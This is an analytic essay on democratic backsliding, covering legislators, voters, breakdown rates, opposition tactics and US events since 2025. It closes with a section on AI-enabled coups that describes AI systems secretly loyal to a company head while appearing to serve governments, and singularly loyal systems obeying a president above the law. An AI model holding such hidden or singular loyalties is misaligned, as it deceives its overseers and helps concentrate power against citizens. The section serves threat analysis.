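In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman studied 16 countries in Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa, as well as the United States. They describe a sequence in which polarization weakens centrist parties, a leader with autocratic aims wins both the executive and a legislative majority, and the leader then gradually removes checks on executive power. They consider control of the legislature crucial. A president can do a lot of damage alone, but can't change most laws and institutions without a compliant majority.

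Neither Correa nor Chávez began with a legislative majority, but both used a constituent assembly to gain control of lawmaking. Even these apparent exceptions therefore support Haggard and Kaufman's emphasis on that control.

A more serious limitation is that all 16 cases are episodes of backsliding. They can show that leaders who weakened democracy usually controlled the legislature, but not how likely such control is to lead to backsliding. British prime ministers usually have a majority, and most haven't tried to end the courts' independence. A majority gives a leader the means to weaken democracy, but it doesn't explain why its members agree to do so.

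Legislators face much the same trade-off as Svolik's voters. Stopping their own leader may protect democracy, but they can also lose the next election and the chance to pass the policies they entered politics for. Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, whose model Grillo and colleagues discuss, argue that they lose the most when the leader is charismatic. A party is therefore least likely to restrain the leader who has the best chance of dominating the country. For example, if a party would have a 50% chance of winning under a replacement, removing a leader with a 70% chance would lower its chances by 20 points, while removing one with a 50% chance would not lower them at all.

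Legislators may also want the new powers for themselves or expect to need them in an emergency. In a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, a legislature accepts a modest expansion of executive power because it might agree with the leader in a future crisis. Refusing the leader's next request would not restore the original limits, so the next expansion is easier to accept, and the leader's authority grows step by step.

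Some legislators stand to gain personally. Chávez's second proposal to abolish presidential term limits also abolished them for legislators. In a polarized country, politicians in established parties may also go along because they fear losing votes to a more extreme rival. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, say that a compliant Senate stood by during Trump's first term while he sought to limit checks on his authority.

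There is much less evidence about legislators than about voters. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, only ten examine checks by politicians, judges or other elites. Researchers can show hypothetical candidates to thousands of citizens, but few members of a governing party would agree to take part in an experiment about turning against their leader.

### Is inequality the underlying cause?

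The American political scientist Susan Stokes argues in her 2025 book *The Backsliders* that income inequality makes democracies more likely to erode. In her account, inequality leaves many people resentful and deepens partisan conflict. Leaders also disparage courts, legislatures and the press, so that their supporters feel they lose little when these institutions weaken.

This fits Svolik's model quite well. Inequality could push voters and party platforms further apart, and constant attacks on institutions could lower γ, the value voters place on fair competition. Venezuela is the clearest example among the countries here, because Chávez built his support around redistribution in a very unequal society.

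Hungary fits the argument about inequality badly, since it was one of the more equal countries in Europe when Orbán returned to power in 2010. In Venezuela, inequality fell during the 2000s while Chávez was removing checks on his power, although earlier inequality may have mattered mainly in bringing him to office.

Haggard and Kaufman accept that economic grievances can create demand for autocratic leaders, but think divisions over ethnicity, religion and national identity can be at least as powerful. Grillo and colleagues note that recent theories have moved away from class conflict, perhaps because people in the same class differ widely in their support for democracy. In 2024, before Stokes's book appeared, Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett argued more broadly that poor economic results don't explain many cases of backsliding. They put more blame on ambitious leaders and on institutions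 too weak to restrain them.

Inequality therefore looks more like a risk factor than a necessary condition. A link across many countries could be real even if Hungary is an exception, but it wouldn't explain why a particular voter or legislator went along.

### Do people care about democracy as much as they say?

In the Democracy Paradox interview, Svolik said that "we are badly mismeasuring whether and how much people care about democracy". When asked in surveys how important it is to live in a democracy, people in most countries choose eight, nine or ten out of ten. But many of those people vote for an undemocratic candidate when they prefer that candidate's policies.

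He is probably right that such answers overstate how much people would give up for democracy, but they are still useful for comparing people. Svolik found that someone who answers ten is more likely to punish an undemocratic candidate than someone who answers two. He has now run similar experiments in about 20 countries and found hardly any group that rewards undemocratic behaviour. So the surveys correctly show that most people value democracy, but they don't show how it ranks against taxes or immigration.

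Whether voters knowingly trade democracy away is less certain. Svolik tests this by first asking respondents to rate practices from unnamed foreign countries, such as prosecuting a journalist who has accused the prime minister of corruption. Most recognise such practices as undemocratic, but some soon vote for a candidate who proposes the same thing. This is good evidence that they don't simply fail to recognise undemocratic practices. They may still be rationalising, because a voter can sincerely believe that prosecuting journalists is wrong in general but that this particular journalist deserves it. Svolik says the question is still open.

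Two other findings don't fit the original model. In experiments in seven European countries, supporters of far-right parties were more willing than others to accept undemocratic candidates. They seemed to care less about democracy than people on the far left did, but no more intensely about policy. The model can't explain this difference because it assumes the same γ for every voter. Grossman, Kronick and colleagues ran a survey experiment about an American governor who improperly appointed a judge. Polarization can't explain their finding that some respondents deferred to any leader with majority support, even one from the opposing party.

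Hungary's election in April 2026 was a test outside a survey. In the interview, recorded before the vote, Svolik pointed out that Péter Magyar was a conservative who had left Fidesz, so Orbán's supporters could vote for a more democratic candidate without moving far on policy. In the model, voters tolerate less manipulation when *x_B* is closer to *x_A*. Magyar won easily, whereas an opposition alliance that included the left had lost by 20 points in 2022. But the economy had also stagnated, and we can't tell from one election how many Hungarians were voting for fairer institutions and how many just wanted a government that would make them better off.

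## How often does gradual aggrandizement end democracy, and what stops it?

Many elected leaders try to weaken the checks on their power and fail. Laebens found 26 cases of executive aggrandizement in democracies between 1989 and 2019. Of the 22 that had finished when she wrote in 2023, only seven (32%) had ended in democratic breakdown. In *Deterring Dictatorship*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020) found a much higher breakdown rate, also with V-Dem data. They counted 96 episodes of decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 that had finished, 65 (77%) ended in breakdown.

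### Why the two counts disagree

Boese and colleagues include coups and go back to 1900, but these differences explain little. They count 36 breakdowns and 14 escapes since 1992, so breakdowns still make up 72%. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell tried to isolate gradual decline in a later version of the same dataset by dropping episodes that lasted less than three years or began with a coup or self-coup. Democracy survived in only seven of the 35 remaining episodes that had ended.

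The size of the decline matters more. Boese and colleagues count an episode only if a country's score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.10 in total. Laebens sets no minimum. She also added three leaders by hand, including Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, because they lost power before doing enough damage for her statistical test to detect.

Laebens lists how far each country's score moved on a related measure, the Liberal Democracy Index. The score fell by less than 0.10 or, under Uribe, rose in eight of the 15 cases where democracy survived, but it fell by more in all seven breakdowns. Leaving out those eight cases gives seven breakdowns in 14 cases, which raises the breakdown rate from 32% to 50%.

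Laebens also leaves out the first leader elected after a period of autocracy, such as Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus. The V-Dem episodes include these leaders, who often govern fragile new democracies.

Much of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of breakdown. Boese and colleagues record a breakdown when a country's scores drop into the range for electoral autocracy and it then holds an election or stays there for five years, even if the leader later leaves. By that rule, democracy in the Philippines broke down in 2019 under Rodrigo Duterte. Laebens counts Philippine democracy as having survived, because Duterte left at the end of his term in 2022.

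Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, show how much this choice matters. Like Boese and colleagues, they identified backsliding by a fall of 0.10 on the Electoral Democracy Index, but they identified breakdowns with a different dataset, which mainly records whether elections are competitive and open to nearly all adults. They found that only eight of 30 backsliding cases between 2000 and 2019 ended in breakdown.

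| Study | Which declines | What counts as breakdown | Cases | Broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laebens | Attempts by elected leaders, large or small | The leader escapes accountability, or opponents remove the leader and democracy lapses | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| Boese and colleagues | Falls of 0.10 or more from any cause | Scores in the autocratic range | 84 | 65 (77%) |
| Williamson and colleagues | Falls of 0.10 or more, gradual only | Scores in the autocratic range | 35 | 28 (80%) |
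| Brownlee and Miao | Falls of 0.10 or more, 2000–2019 | Elections no longer competitive | 30 | 8 (27%) |

The last figure is probably too low, because Brownlee and Miao count a country as a survivor if it hadn't broken down by the end of 2019, even if its leader was still dismantling checks. They also found 20 breakdowns with no earlier fall of 0.10, more than half of them takeovers by incumbents. They conclude that backsliding predicts breakdown poorly, but these 20 cases could equally mean that a threshold of 0.10 misses many takeovers until they are complete.

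Estimates of the share of large declines that end in breakdown range from about a quarter to four fifths. They depend heavily on whether a democracy counts as broken down while its leader can still lose an election. Hungary is the clearest example. Williamson and colleagues date its breakdown to 2018, and Laebens lists Orbán among six leaders who completed a takeover, but voters removed him in 2026.

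Four of Laebens's cases were unresolved when she wrote, and two of them have since ended in favour of democracy. Poland's ruling party lost the 2023 election. In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to postpone the 2024 election, the Constitutional Council overruled him, and an opposition candidate won. Counting these two lowers her breakdown rate from 32% to 29%. Mexico is harder to classify because Andrés Manuel López Obrador left at his term limit in 2024, but his party stayed in power and has made judges stand for election. India's Narendra Modi won a third term in 2024, although his party lost its own majority.

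### Elections, term limits and disloyal successors

Half of the 22 leaders in Laebens's finished cases left by the ordinary rules, six by losing an election and five by reaching a term limit. Another five left in less orderly ways. For example, protests and international pressure forced Nikola Gruevski of North Macedonia to resign, and an uprising ousted Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine.

Term limits often work because successors turn on their patrons. Uribe in Colombia, Ian Khama in Botswana and Correa in Ecuador handed power to allies who then broke with them. South Africa's Jacob Zuma failed to get his preferred successor chosen as leader of the governing party, and resigned when he faced a vote of no confidence. Staying in office is the only sure way to avoid a disloyal successor, which is one reason leaders attack term limits.

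A leader's position usually strengthens with time in office. Laebens expects leaders to need at least two terms to gain lasting control over other institutions, except where these were weak to begin with. Nine leaders in her data governed for more than two terms. Five completed a takeover, three lost power irregularly, and Modi's case was still open. None of the nine had lost office through an election until Orbán did. But long tenure is partly a sign of strength, since unpopular leaders tend to lose before a third term.

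Of the 16 leaders who had left office, ten later faced criminal charges, mostly for abuses of power or corruption. The risk of prosecution should discourage new leaders from following their example, but it also gives a leader who has already broken the law a strong reason to stay in office.

### Should the opposition wait for the next election?

Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, argue that the opposition's tactics help decide whether democracy survives. They call an opposition moderate if it tries to block particular measures and otherwise waits for the next election, and radical if it tries to force the leader out before then. Challenging a decree in court is moderate, while asking judges to ban the ruling party is radical.

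A comparison of Turkey, Venezuela, Thailand, Ecuador and Bolivia found that opponents in all five mostly stayed moderate during the leader's first term, partly because they were unsure of his intentions and expected another chance to beat him. Their tactics diverged after he won again.

Thailand's Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra won 61% of the party-list vote in 2005. The next year his family sold about $2 billion of telecommunications shares without paying tax, and protesters asked the king to replace him. Thaksin called an election, but the main opposition parties boycotted it to provoke a constitutional crisis, and about 40 seats stayed empty. The army removed him that September. Voters brought his allies back in 2007, and the conflict continued until the army took power again in 2014.

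Ecuador's opposition was more patient with Correa, although he had sidelined Congress, packed courts with supporters and prosecuted journalists. When protesters chanted "Out, Correa, out!", the mayor of Guayaquil, Jaime Nebot, told them to vote him out. The opposition won important local elections in 2014 as the economic boom ended. Correa's allies abolished presidential term limits the following year, but he decided not to run in 2017. His successor, Lenín Moreno, supported restoring the limits.

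Failed attempts to remove a leader can also give him allies and excuses. After Turkey's chief prosecutor tried to have the AKP banned in 2008, rumours of a second case led the party to propose its judicial reforms of 2010. Cleary and Öztürk doubt that Erdoğan could have won over so many liberals if the courts had not seemed to overstep their authority. The failed coups against Chávez and Erdoğan helped them similarly.

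Waiting can work even when each election is less fair than the last. Suppose an opposition has a 40% chance of winning the first election, a 25% chance of winning the second and a 15% chance of winning the third. Its chance of winning at least one is 62%. This holds only if the leader lets the opposition compete and leaves office if he loses, which Maduro refused to do in 2024.

Opposition to a leader does not always stay moderate. In Bolivia, opponents of Evo Morales were mostly moderate from 2009 to 2018 and defeated his attempt to end term limits in a 2016 referendum. A court then let him run anyway. After a disputed election in 2019, protests turned violent, the military suggested that he resign, and he did. Cleary and Öztürk thought a quick return to democracy unlikely, but Bolivia held a competitive election in October 2020, which Morales's party won.

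Evidence from five countries can't establish that radical tactics cause democratic breakdown. Oppositions may become radical because the leader has already closed off other ways of winning, so democracy may have been in more danger from the start. Ukraine is also a counterexample, since protesters drove out Yanukovych in 2014 and Laebens still counts democracy there as having survived. The best evidence for moderation is that leaders used the opportunities that failed coups and boycotts gave them, but this is much weaker evidence that waiting would have stopped them.

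### Do aspiring autocrats defeat themselves?

Williamson and colleagues put more weight on the leader's mistakes. They excluded two of their seven survivors, Lesotho and Moldova, because elected leaders had not driven the decline. They paired each of the other five with the breakdown that had the most similar starting year and starting democracy score.

| Democracy survived | Democracy broke down |
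|---|---|
| India, 1971–1975 | Sri Lanka, 1970–1983 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–2018 | India, 2000–2017 |
| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | Turkey, 2005–2013 |
| South Korea, 2008–2014 | Hungary, 2006–2018 |
| Slovenia, 2011–2021 | Hungary, 2006–2018 |

South Korea and Hungary, for instance, began with almost the same score (0.846 and 0.853). Leaders in both columns used similar methods, such as restricting the media and putting loyalists in charge of institutions meant to check them. Where democracy survived, economic mismanagement or corruption led to protests, and the leaders responded badly, overestimating their own popularity and underestimating the institutions that could still stop them. Where democracy broke down, leaders avoided such crises or blamed them on minorities and other supposed enemies.

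India's Prime Minister Indira Gandhi is a good example of overconfidence. She imposed emergency rule in 1975 and jailed her opponents, then called an election in 1977 and lost.

The explanation is hard to test because a decision looks much more like a blunder once the leader has lost. Erdoğan presided over very high inflation but won the next election. Orbán appears in two of the five pairs as a leader who avoided serious errors, but eight years after his episode ended, economic trouble and scandal helped to defeat him. Matching on two characteristics also leaves out other differences that could have affected the outcome. Ecuador and Turkey, for example, differ in wealth, region and the power of their armies.

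These leaders remained vulnerable to their mistakes. A policy failure hurts a leader only if journalists can report it, rivals can run against him and someone can enforce the election result. Aggrandizement gradually removes those conditions, so a leader can survive more mistakes.

### Does wealth protect a democracy?

Brownlee and Miao argue that commentators have paid too much attention to leaders such as Erdoğan and too little to the countries they govern. They analysed 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019 and found that income per person, excluding oil and similar revenue, best predicted whether democracy survived. The last column of the table converts their 20-year figures into a yearly risk, assuming that risk stays constant.

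| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Implied risk of breakdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Slightly over 1 in 3 | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

Older research found that, apart from major fuel exporters, no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever broken down. Turkey was about 70% richer than that when it stopped meeting the minimum standard for an electoral democracy. Brownlee and Miao treat Turkey as an outlier, but they acknowledge that wealth now seems to protect democracy better against soldiers than against elected leaders.

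Their figures are also of little use for estimating the risk in the very richest countries. The implied risk drops by a little over one percentage point each time income doubles, so it would reach zero not far above $20,000. That pattern can show that rich democracies seldom fail, but not how small the risk is in any one of them.

Boese and colleagues help explain the exception by estimating separately what makes a democracy start to decline and what makes a declining democracy break down. Higher income made decline less likely to start, but neither income nor economic growth explained much about which declining democracies broke down. Declining democracies were more likely to survive if they had independent courts, long experience of democracy and democratic neighbours. Legislatures that could constrain the executive helped prevent decline but had no clear effect once it had started.

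Wealth may therefore protect democracy mainly by preventing decline from starting. The evidence on what happens once decline is under way is weaker than the evidence linking income to its start, because it covers only 330 country-years of decline and could miss a small effect. The finding about courts is also partly circular. A leader who hasn't yet captured the courts has usually made less progress towards autocracy, so strong courts may be a sign of an early stage as well as a defence. Boese and colleagues reduce this problem by using court scores from the previous year.

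In 2022, Brownlee and Miao wrote that it wasn't hard to imagine ordinary political outcomes for Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro, Poland's Jarosław Kaczyński, Hungary's Orbán and India's Modi. Their optimism has partly held up, in that Bolsonaro, Kaczyński's party and Orbán have all since lost elections. But Bolsonaro's departure was hardly routine, because his supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023 and a court later convicted him of plotting a coup.

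In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) similarly estimated that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low, far below that of any democracy that had failed. He based the estimate on countries' economic and political characteristics, and found that democracies with high incomes and long democratic histories were more likely to survive. He also found little evidence that weaker public support for democracy or declining norms among politicians had caused past breakdowns, although both are hard to measure.

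Treisman's estimate is a baseline for a country with America's wealth and history, so it doesn't account for what a particular president is doing. If a president began defying every court ruling, the estimate would stay the same, because the country would still be rich and have two centuries of elections behind it.

### The United States since 2025

The United States is now the hardest test of these arguments because it combines unusually strong protection with an unusually fast decline. V-Dem's 2026 annual report shows the US score on the Liberal Democracy Index falling by 24% in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, a loss of about 0.18 from a starting score of roughly 0.75. According to Laebens, the score fell by 0.112 over his entire first term.

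The index combines two parts, each scored from 0 to 1. The electoral part (*E*) covers elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The liberal part (*L*) covers civil liberties, equality before the law, and how far courts and the legislature constrain the executive. After rescaling the electoral part, V-Dem calculates:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25*E* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*EL*

The last term means that a country can't fully make up for weak courts with good elections, or the reverse. If *E* stays at 0.8 while *L* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index falls by 25%, from 0.785 to 0.59, although elections haven't changed. A fall of 24% therefore doesn't mean that American elections became 24% less fair.

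V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for experts who are habitually harsher or more lenient than others, but that doesn't fully answer Little and Meng's objection about shifting standards. Laebens adds that well-known cases such as Hungary and Turkey may teach experts to see the same pattern elsewhere. Many people qualified to judge the American case work at universities whose funding the administration has cut or threatened, so they are to some extent parties to the dispute.

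These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure but weaker reasons to doubt its direction, because much of what Trump has done is on the public record. He dismissed members of independent agencies, withheld money that Congress had approved, and issued orders punishing law firms that had represented or employed his opponents.

The administration argues in its defence that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. On this view, Trump is making the government more accountable, because officials he can't dismiss answer to nobody voters can remove. The administration also says that he is carrying out the promises he was elected on, and that unelected judges have obstructed him. This is a serious argument about who should control federal agencies, but it is a much weaker justification for the orders punishing private law firms for their choice of clients. All four firms that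 sued over those orders won in the district courts.

The US Supreme Court has ruled both for and against Trump. In May 2025 it let him remove members of two independent agencies while their cases continued, and in June it sharply limited the power of district judges to block a policy across the whole country. In December it refused to let him deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area. In February 2026 it ruled by six votes to three that an emergency powers law didn't authorise his sweeping tariffs. Trump attacked the decision, then used a different law to impose new tariffs. Venezuela's high court, by contrast, hardly ever ruled against the government.

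If Boese and colleagues are right that courts matter most once decline has begun, these rulings are more reassuring than the country's wealth. But a court can take months to stop an illegal policy, and it depends on the executive to obey.

Elections are the other main check, and the president has little direct power over them. States run American elections under rules that Congress can change. In March 2025 Trump ordered that people using the federal registration form prove their citizenship with documents, but in October a federal judge ruled that he had no authority to impose this requirement himself. His allies in the states have more power over elections, and in Texas they redrew the congressional districts.

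The November 2026 midterm elections decide control of Congress, but not the presidency. A majority in either chamber can investigate the executive and refuse to pass its budget. Removing a president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a midterm can restore a check without ending an attempt at aggrandizement.

A low starting risk can also rise a long way and still leave breakdown unlikely. Brownlee and Miao's figure for a country with an income of $20,000 implies a risk of about 0.6% over four years. If, purely for illustration, a decline this steep were 20 times as common in democracies about to fail as in others, the risk would rise to about 11%. That is far too high to ignore, but survival would still be much more likely than breakdown.

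The Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term. By Laebens's criteria, his attempt will have failed if he leaves office in January 2029 and cannot control his successor.

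## How could AI change what an incumbent needs from other people?

Fujimori needed soldiers to keep lawmakers out of Congress, Orbán needed legislators to pass his laws, and Maduro needed an electoral council to declare him the winner. Erdoğan took years to refill Turkey's courts after the purge. A leader who can't find enough willing people has to move more slowly or settle for less power. AI could loosen this limit by doing some of the work that leaders now need people for. There is good evidence that AI can help governments watch people and that it can persuade them, but much less evidence that it could replace the soldiers, officials and politicians a takeover depends on.

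### The case that AI could replace a leader's helpers

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group relies on advanced AI systems to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when it was written. These systems would outperform top human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots able to replace soldiers. The report identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

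An AI system has *singular loyalty* if it obeys one person or office above the law and other authorities. A president who gives an illegal order today needs people to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. A singularly loyal system would carry it out. Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure for government systems that follow the law. But a president has authority over officials and soldiers, so a demand that the AI systems replacing them obey him can sound reasonable, especially during a war or other emergency.

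An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose company had automated its own research could have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to later ones, including those that governments and armies buy. They thought this would have been very hard to do to a prominent system in 2025 without anyone noticing. A president could also be the victim, since a bureaucracy of AI systems that seemed loyal to him might secretly serve their manufacturer.

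*Exclusive access* means a few people can use far more capable AI systems than everyone else. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they use them internally for months before releasing them. Governments may also restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few officials. A leader with much better AI advice than the opposition, the courts and the press might outmanoeuvre them all, but equal access would cancel much of that advantage.

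Together these could lead to what Davidson and colleagues call an executive coup, even if the armed forces used no AI. Their term covers gradual takeovers as well as sudden ones, and Davidson told the AXRP podcast that Venezuela was the best example. In their scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win elections by huge margins, watch the public and prosecute opponents selectively. He could also replace officials with loyal AI systems, even in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. Eventually, with few people left who can stop him, he dissolves the legislature.

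Much of this resembles what Chávez did with loyal people, and AI would mainly let an incumbent do it on a larger scale. Governments usually have too few staff to make full use of their legal powers. A tax office that can audit one business in a hundred, for example, can harass only a few of the government's critics. If AI let it audit every business, it could find some irregularity at many of them and pursue only those that donate to the opposition.

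The scenario is weakest at its beginning, because officials have to buy, install and connect the systems that will replace them, and judges have to allow it. They would have good reason to object while they still could. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who pushes ahead despite resignations, with the courts yielding to pressure. That is plausible where a leader already controls the courts, but such a leader already has much of the cooperation that AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

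### Obeying the president or obeying the law

Most orders that presidents give are legal, so an AI system that obeys the president would usually do the same thing as one that obeys the law. But in Seoul on the night of 3 December 2024, when some soldiers stalled, a system that put the president first would have sealed the National Assembly chamber to keep legislators from voting, while one that put the law first would have refused.

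Designers may never settle whether military robots should put the law or the head of state first. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, an army hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both, with no clear rule for conflicts between them. Existing military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If machines replaced the operators too, that check would disappear unless someone built it into the machines. Davidson said on AXRP that it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow only the president's instructions.

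A rule to obey the law is also hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. A system that deferred to the highest court would have accepted Maduro's victory in 2024, because the Supreme Tribunal confirmed it. AI systems tend to know less about their situation than people do, so a leader could mislead them. And a system that followed the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no officer would take seriously.

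Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would protect less well against executive aggrandizement than against a self-coup, because aggrandizement often works through legal measures. The system would have processed every dismissal under Turkey's emergency decrees and enforced each of Orbán's cardinal laws in Hungary. Human officials might have stalled or leaked, although most in both countries complied.

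### Which jobs could machines do?

| People | What AI might do | What would still need people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Planning, reconnaissance and eventually fighting | Holding buildings, controlling crowds | Conjectural for full replacement |
| Police | Identifying and tracking people | Arrests, searches, patrols | Observed for surveillance |
| Civil servants | Processing files, drafting decisions | Inspections, posts that the law reserves for people | Conjectural for whole agencies |
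| Prosecutors | Searching records, drafting charges | Bringing a case and answering for it in court | Conjectural |
| Censors and propagandists | Filtering posts, writing messages, holding conversations | Deciding what to suppress, winning access to an audience | Experimental for persuasion |
| Party allies | Strategy, legal drafting, campaign work | Votes in parliament and cabinet | Conjectural |
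| Workers who could strike | A growing share of desk work | Most physical work | Conjectural for breaking strikes |

AI could help a leader without replacing everyone in an office. A ministry that needs 2,000 people will employ many who merely tolerate the government. If AI let 50 people do the same work, a leader could staff the ministry entirely with committed supporters. A few loyal prosecutors could likewise sign charges that AI had prepared, though they would still need a judge to convict.

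Party allies are the hardest to replace because a leader needs them for the offices they hold. Erdoğan still lacks the votes in parliament that would let him run again, and AI cannot cast those votes. AI might help a leader win enough seats that a few defections no longer matter. It could also make him less dependent on local politicians who raise money and knock on doors, which would weaken their influence over him.

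### Surveillance in China

The best evidence from actual government use concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest in China since the early 2010s with police purchases of the technology and found that police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest.

It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually encourages unrest increased it less where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to those cities being richer or more modern.

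Police agencies that had bought more facial recognition hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. So the technology replaced some police work, but agencies still needed analysts to use it and officers to act on what the analysts found.

This is an early result about a narrow technology in a country that was never a democracy. A fall in unrest doesn't show that people came to support the government, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their findings are most relevant to what an incumbent could do after taking control of the police, when protest is one of the few checks left.

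### Can AI do a propagandist's job?

Persuasion is one of the capabilities on Davidson and colleagues' list, and AI now outperforms experts at it, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

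| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

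AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims the AI made predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. This would make AI persuasion useful to a government with little regard for the truth.

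In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

These effects faded quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

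An incumbent would therefore gain most from conversations held shortly before a vote, or repeated often. Such conversations would be harder to arrange than those in the experiment, in which participants were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes about an assigned topic. The 13-point shift was also measured on a scale of agreement, so it can't be read as a share of the vote, and loyalty to a party may be harder to change than an opinion about one policy. The results give little reason to expect the landslide victories in Davidson and colleagues' scenario.

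They do make exclusive access more worrying. If both sides use equally persuasive systems, their efforts may partly cancel out, and cheap persuasion could even help an opposition that has no television channels. A government that could keep its rivals from using such systems, or from reaching voters with them, would have a real advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could also give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

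### Force and strikes

Physical policing is the largest gap in what machines can do. Police and soldiers have to search homes, arrest people, guard prisons and move crowds, and no country has machines that can do this on a large scale. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. They acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

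A leader might not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten were enough to carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small forces can succeed when other units don't intervene. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that a leader might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of a country's military AI systems, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

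But seizing a capital takes far fewer people than policing a country afterwards. A machine that can shoot is probably also easier to build than one that can carry a protester out of a doorway unharmed. A leader who relied on armed machines might have few options between ignoring a crowd and killing people in it.

Automating even a few units could still make human soldiers more likely to obey. An officer who will obey only if he thinks the president has more than a 75% chance of success would refuse if he put the chance at 60%. If he learned that some units were machines certain to obey, his estimate might rise to 80%, and he would then obey too.

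Davidson and colleagues also suggest that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. A government that could tax AI companies instead of citizens might, like some oil-rich governments, care less about keeping the public prosperous. Nobody has tested either idea. After Chávez dismissed striking oil workers, he needed other people to keep the oil flowing. AI could replace striking office staff more easily than drilling crews, lorry drivers or the electricians who keep data centres running.

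### Can an AI developer refuse?

Using AI also makes a leader dependent on the companies that build it. According to Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allow their use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive wrote at the time that the military already relied on Claude for work such as intelligence analysis (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

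Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's Parnell as saying that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. Anthropic replied that its limits concerned two broad kinds of use and gave it no role in operations.

President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on department work. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and Trump's wider ban, and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington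 upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version it supplied once that version was deployed. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

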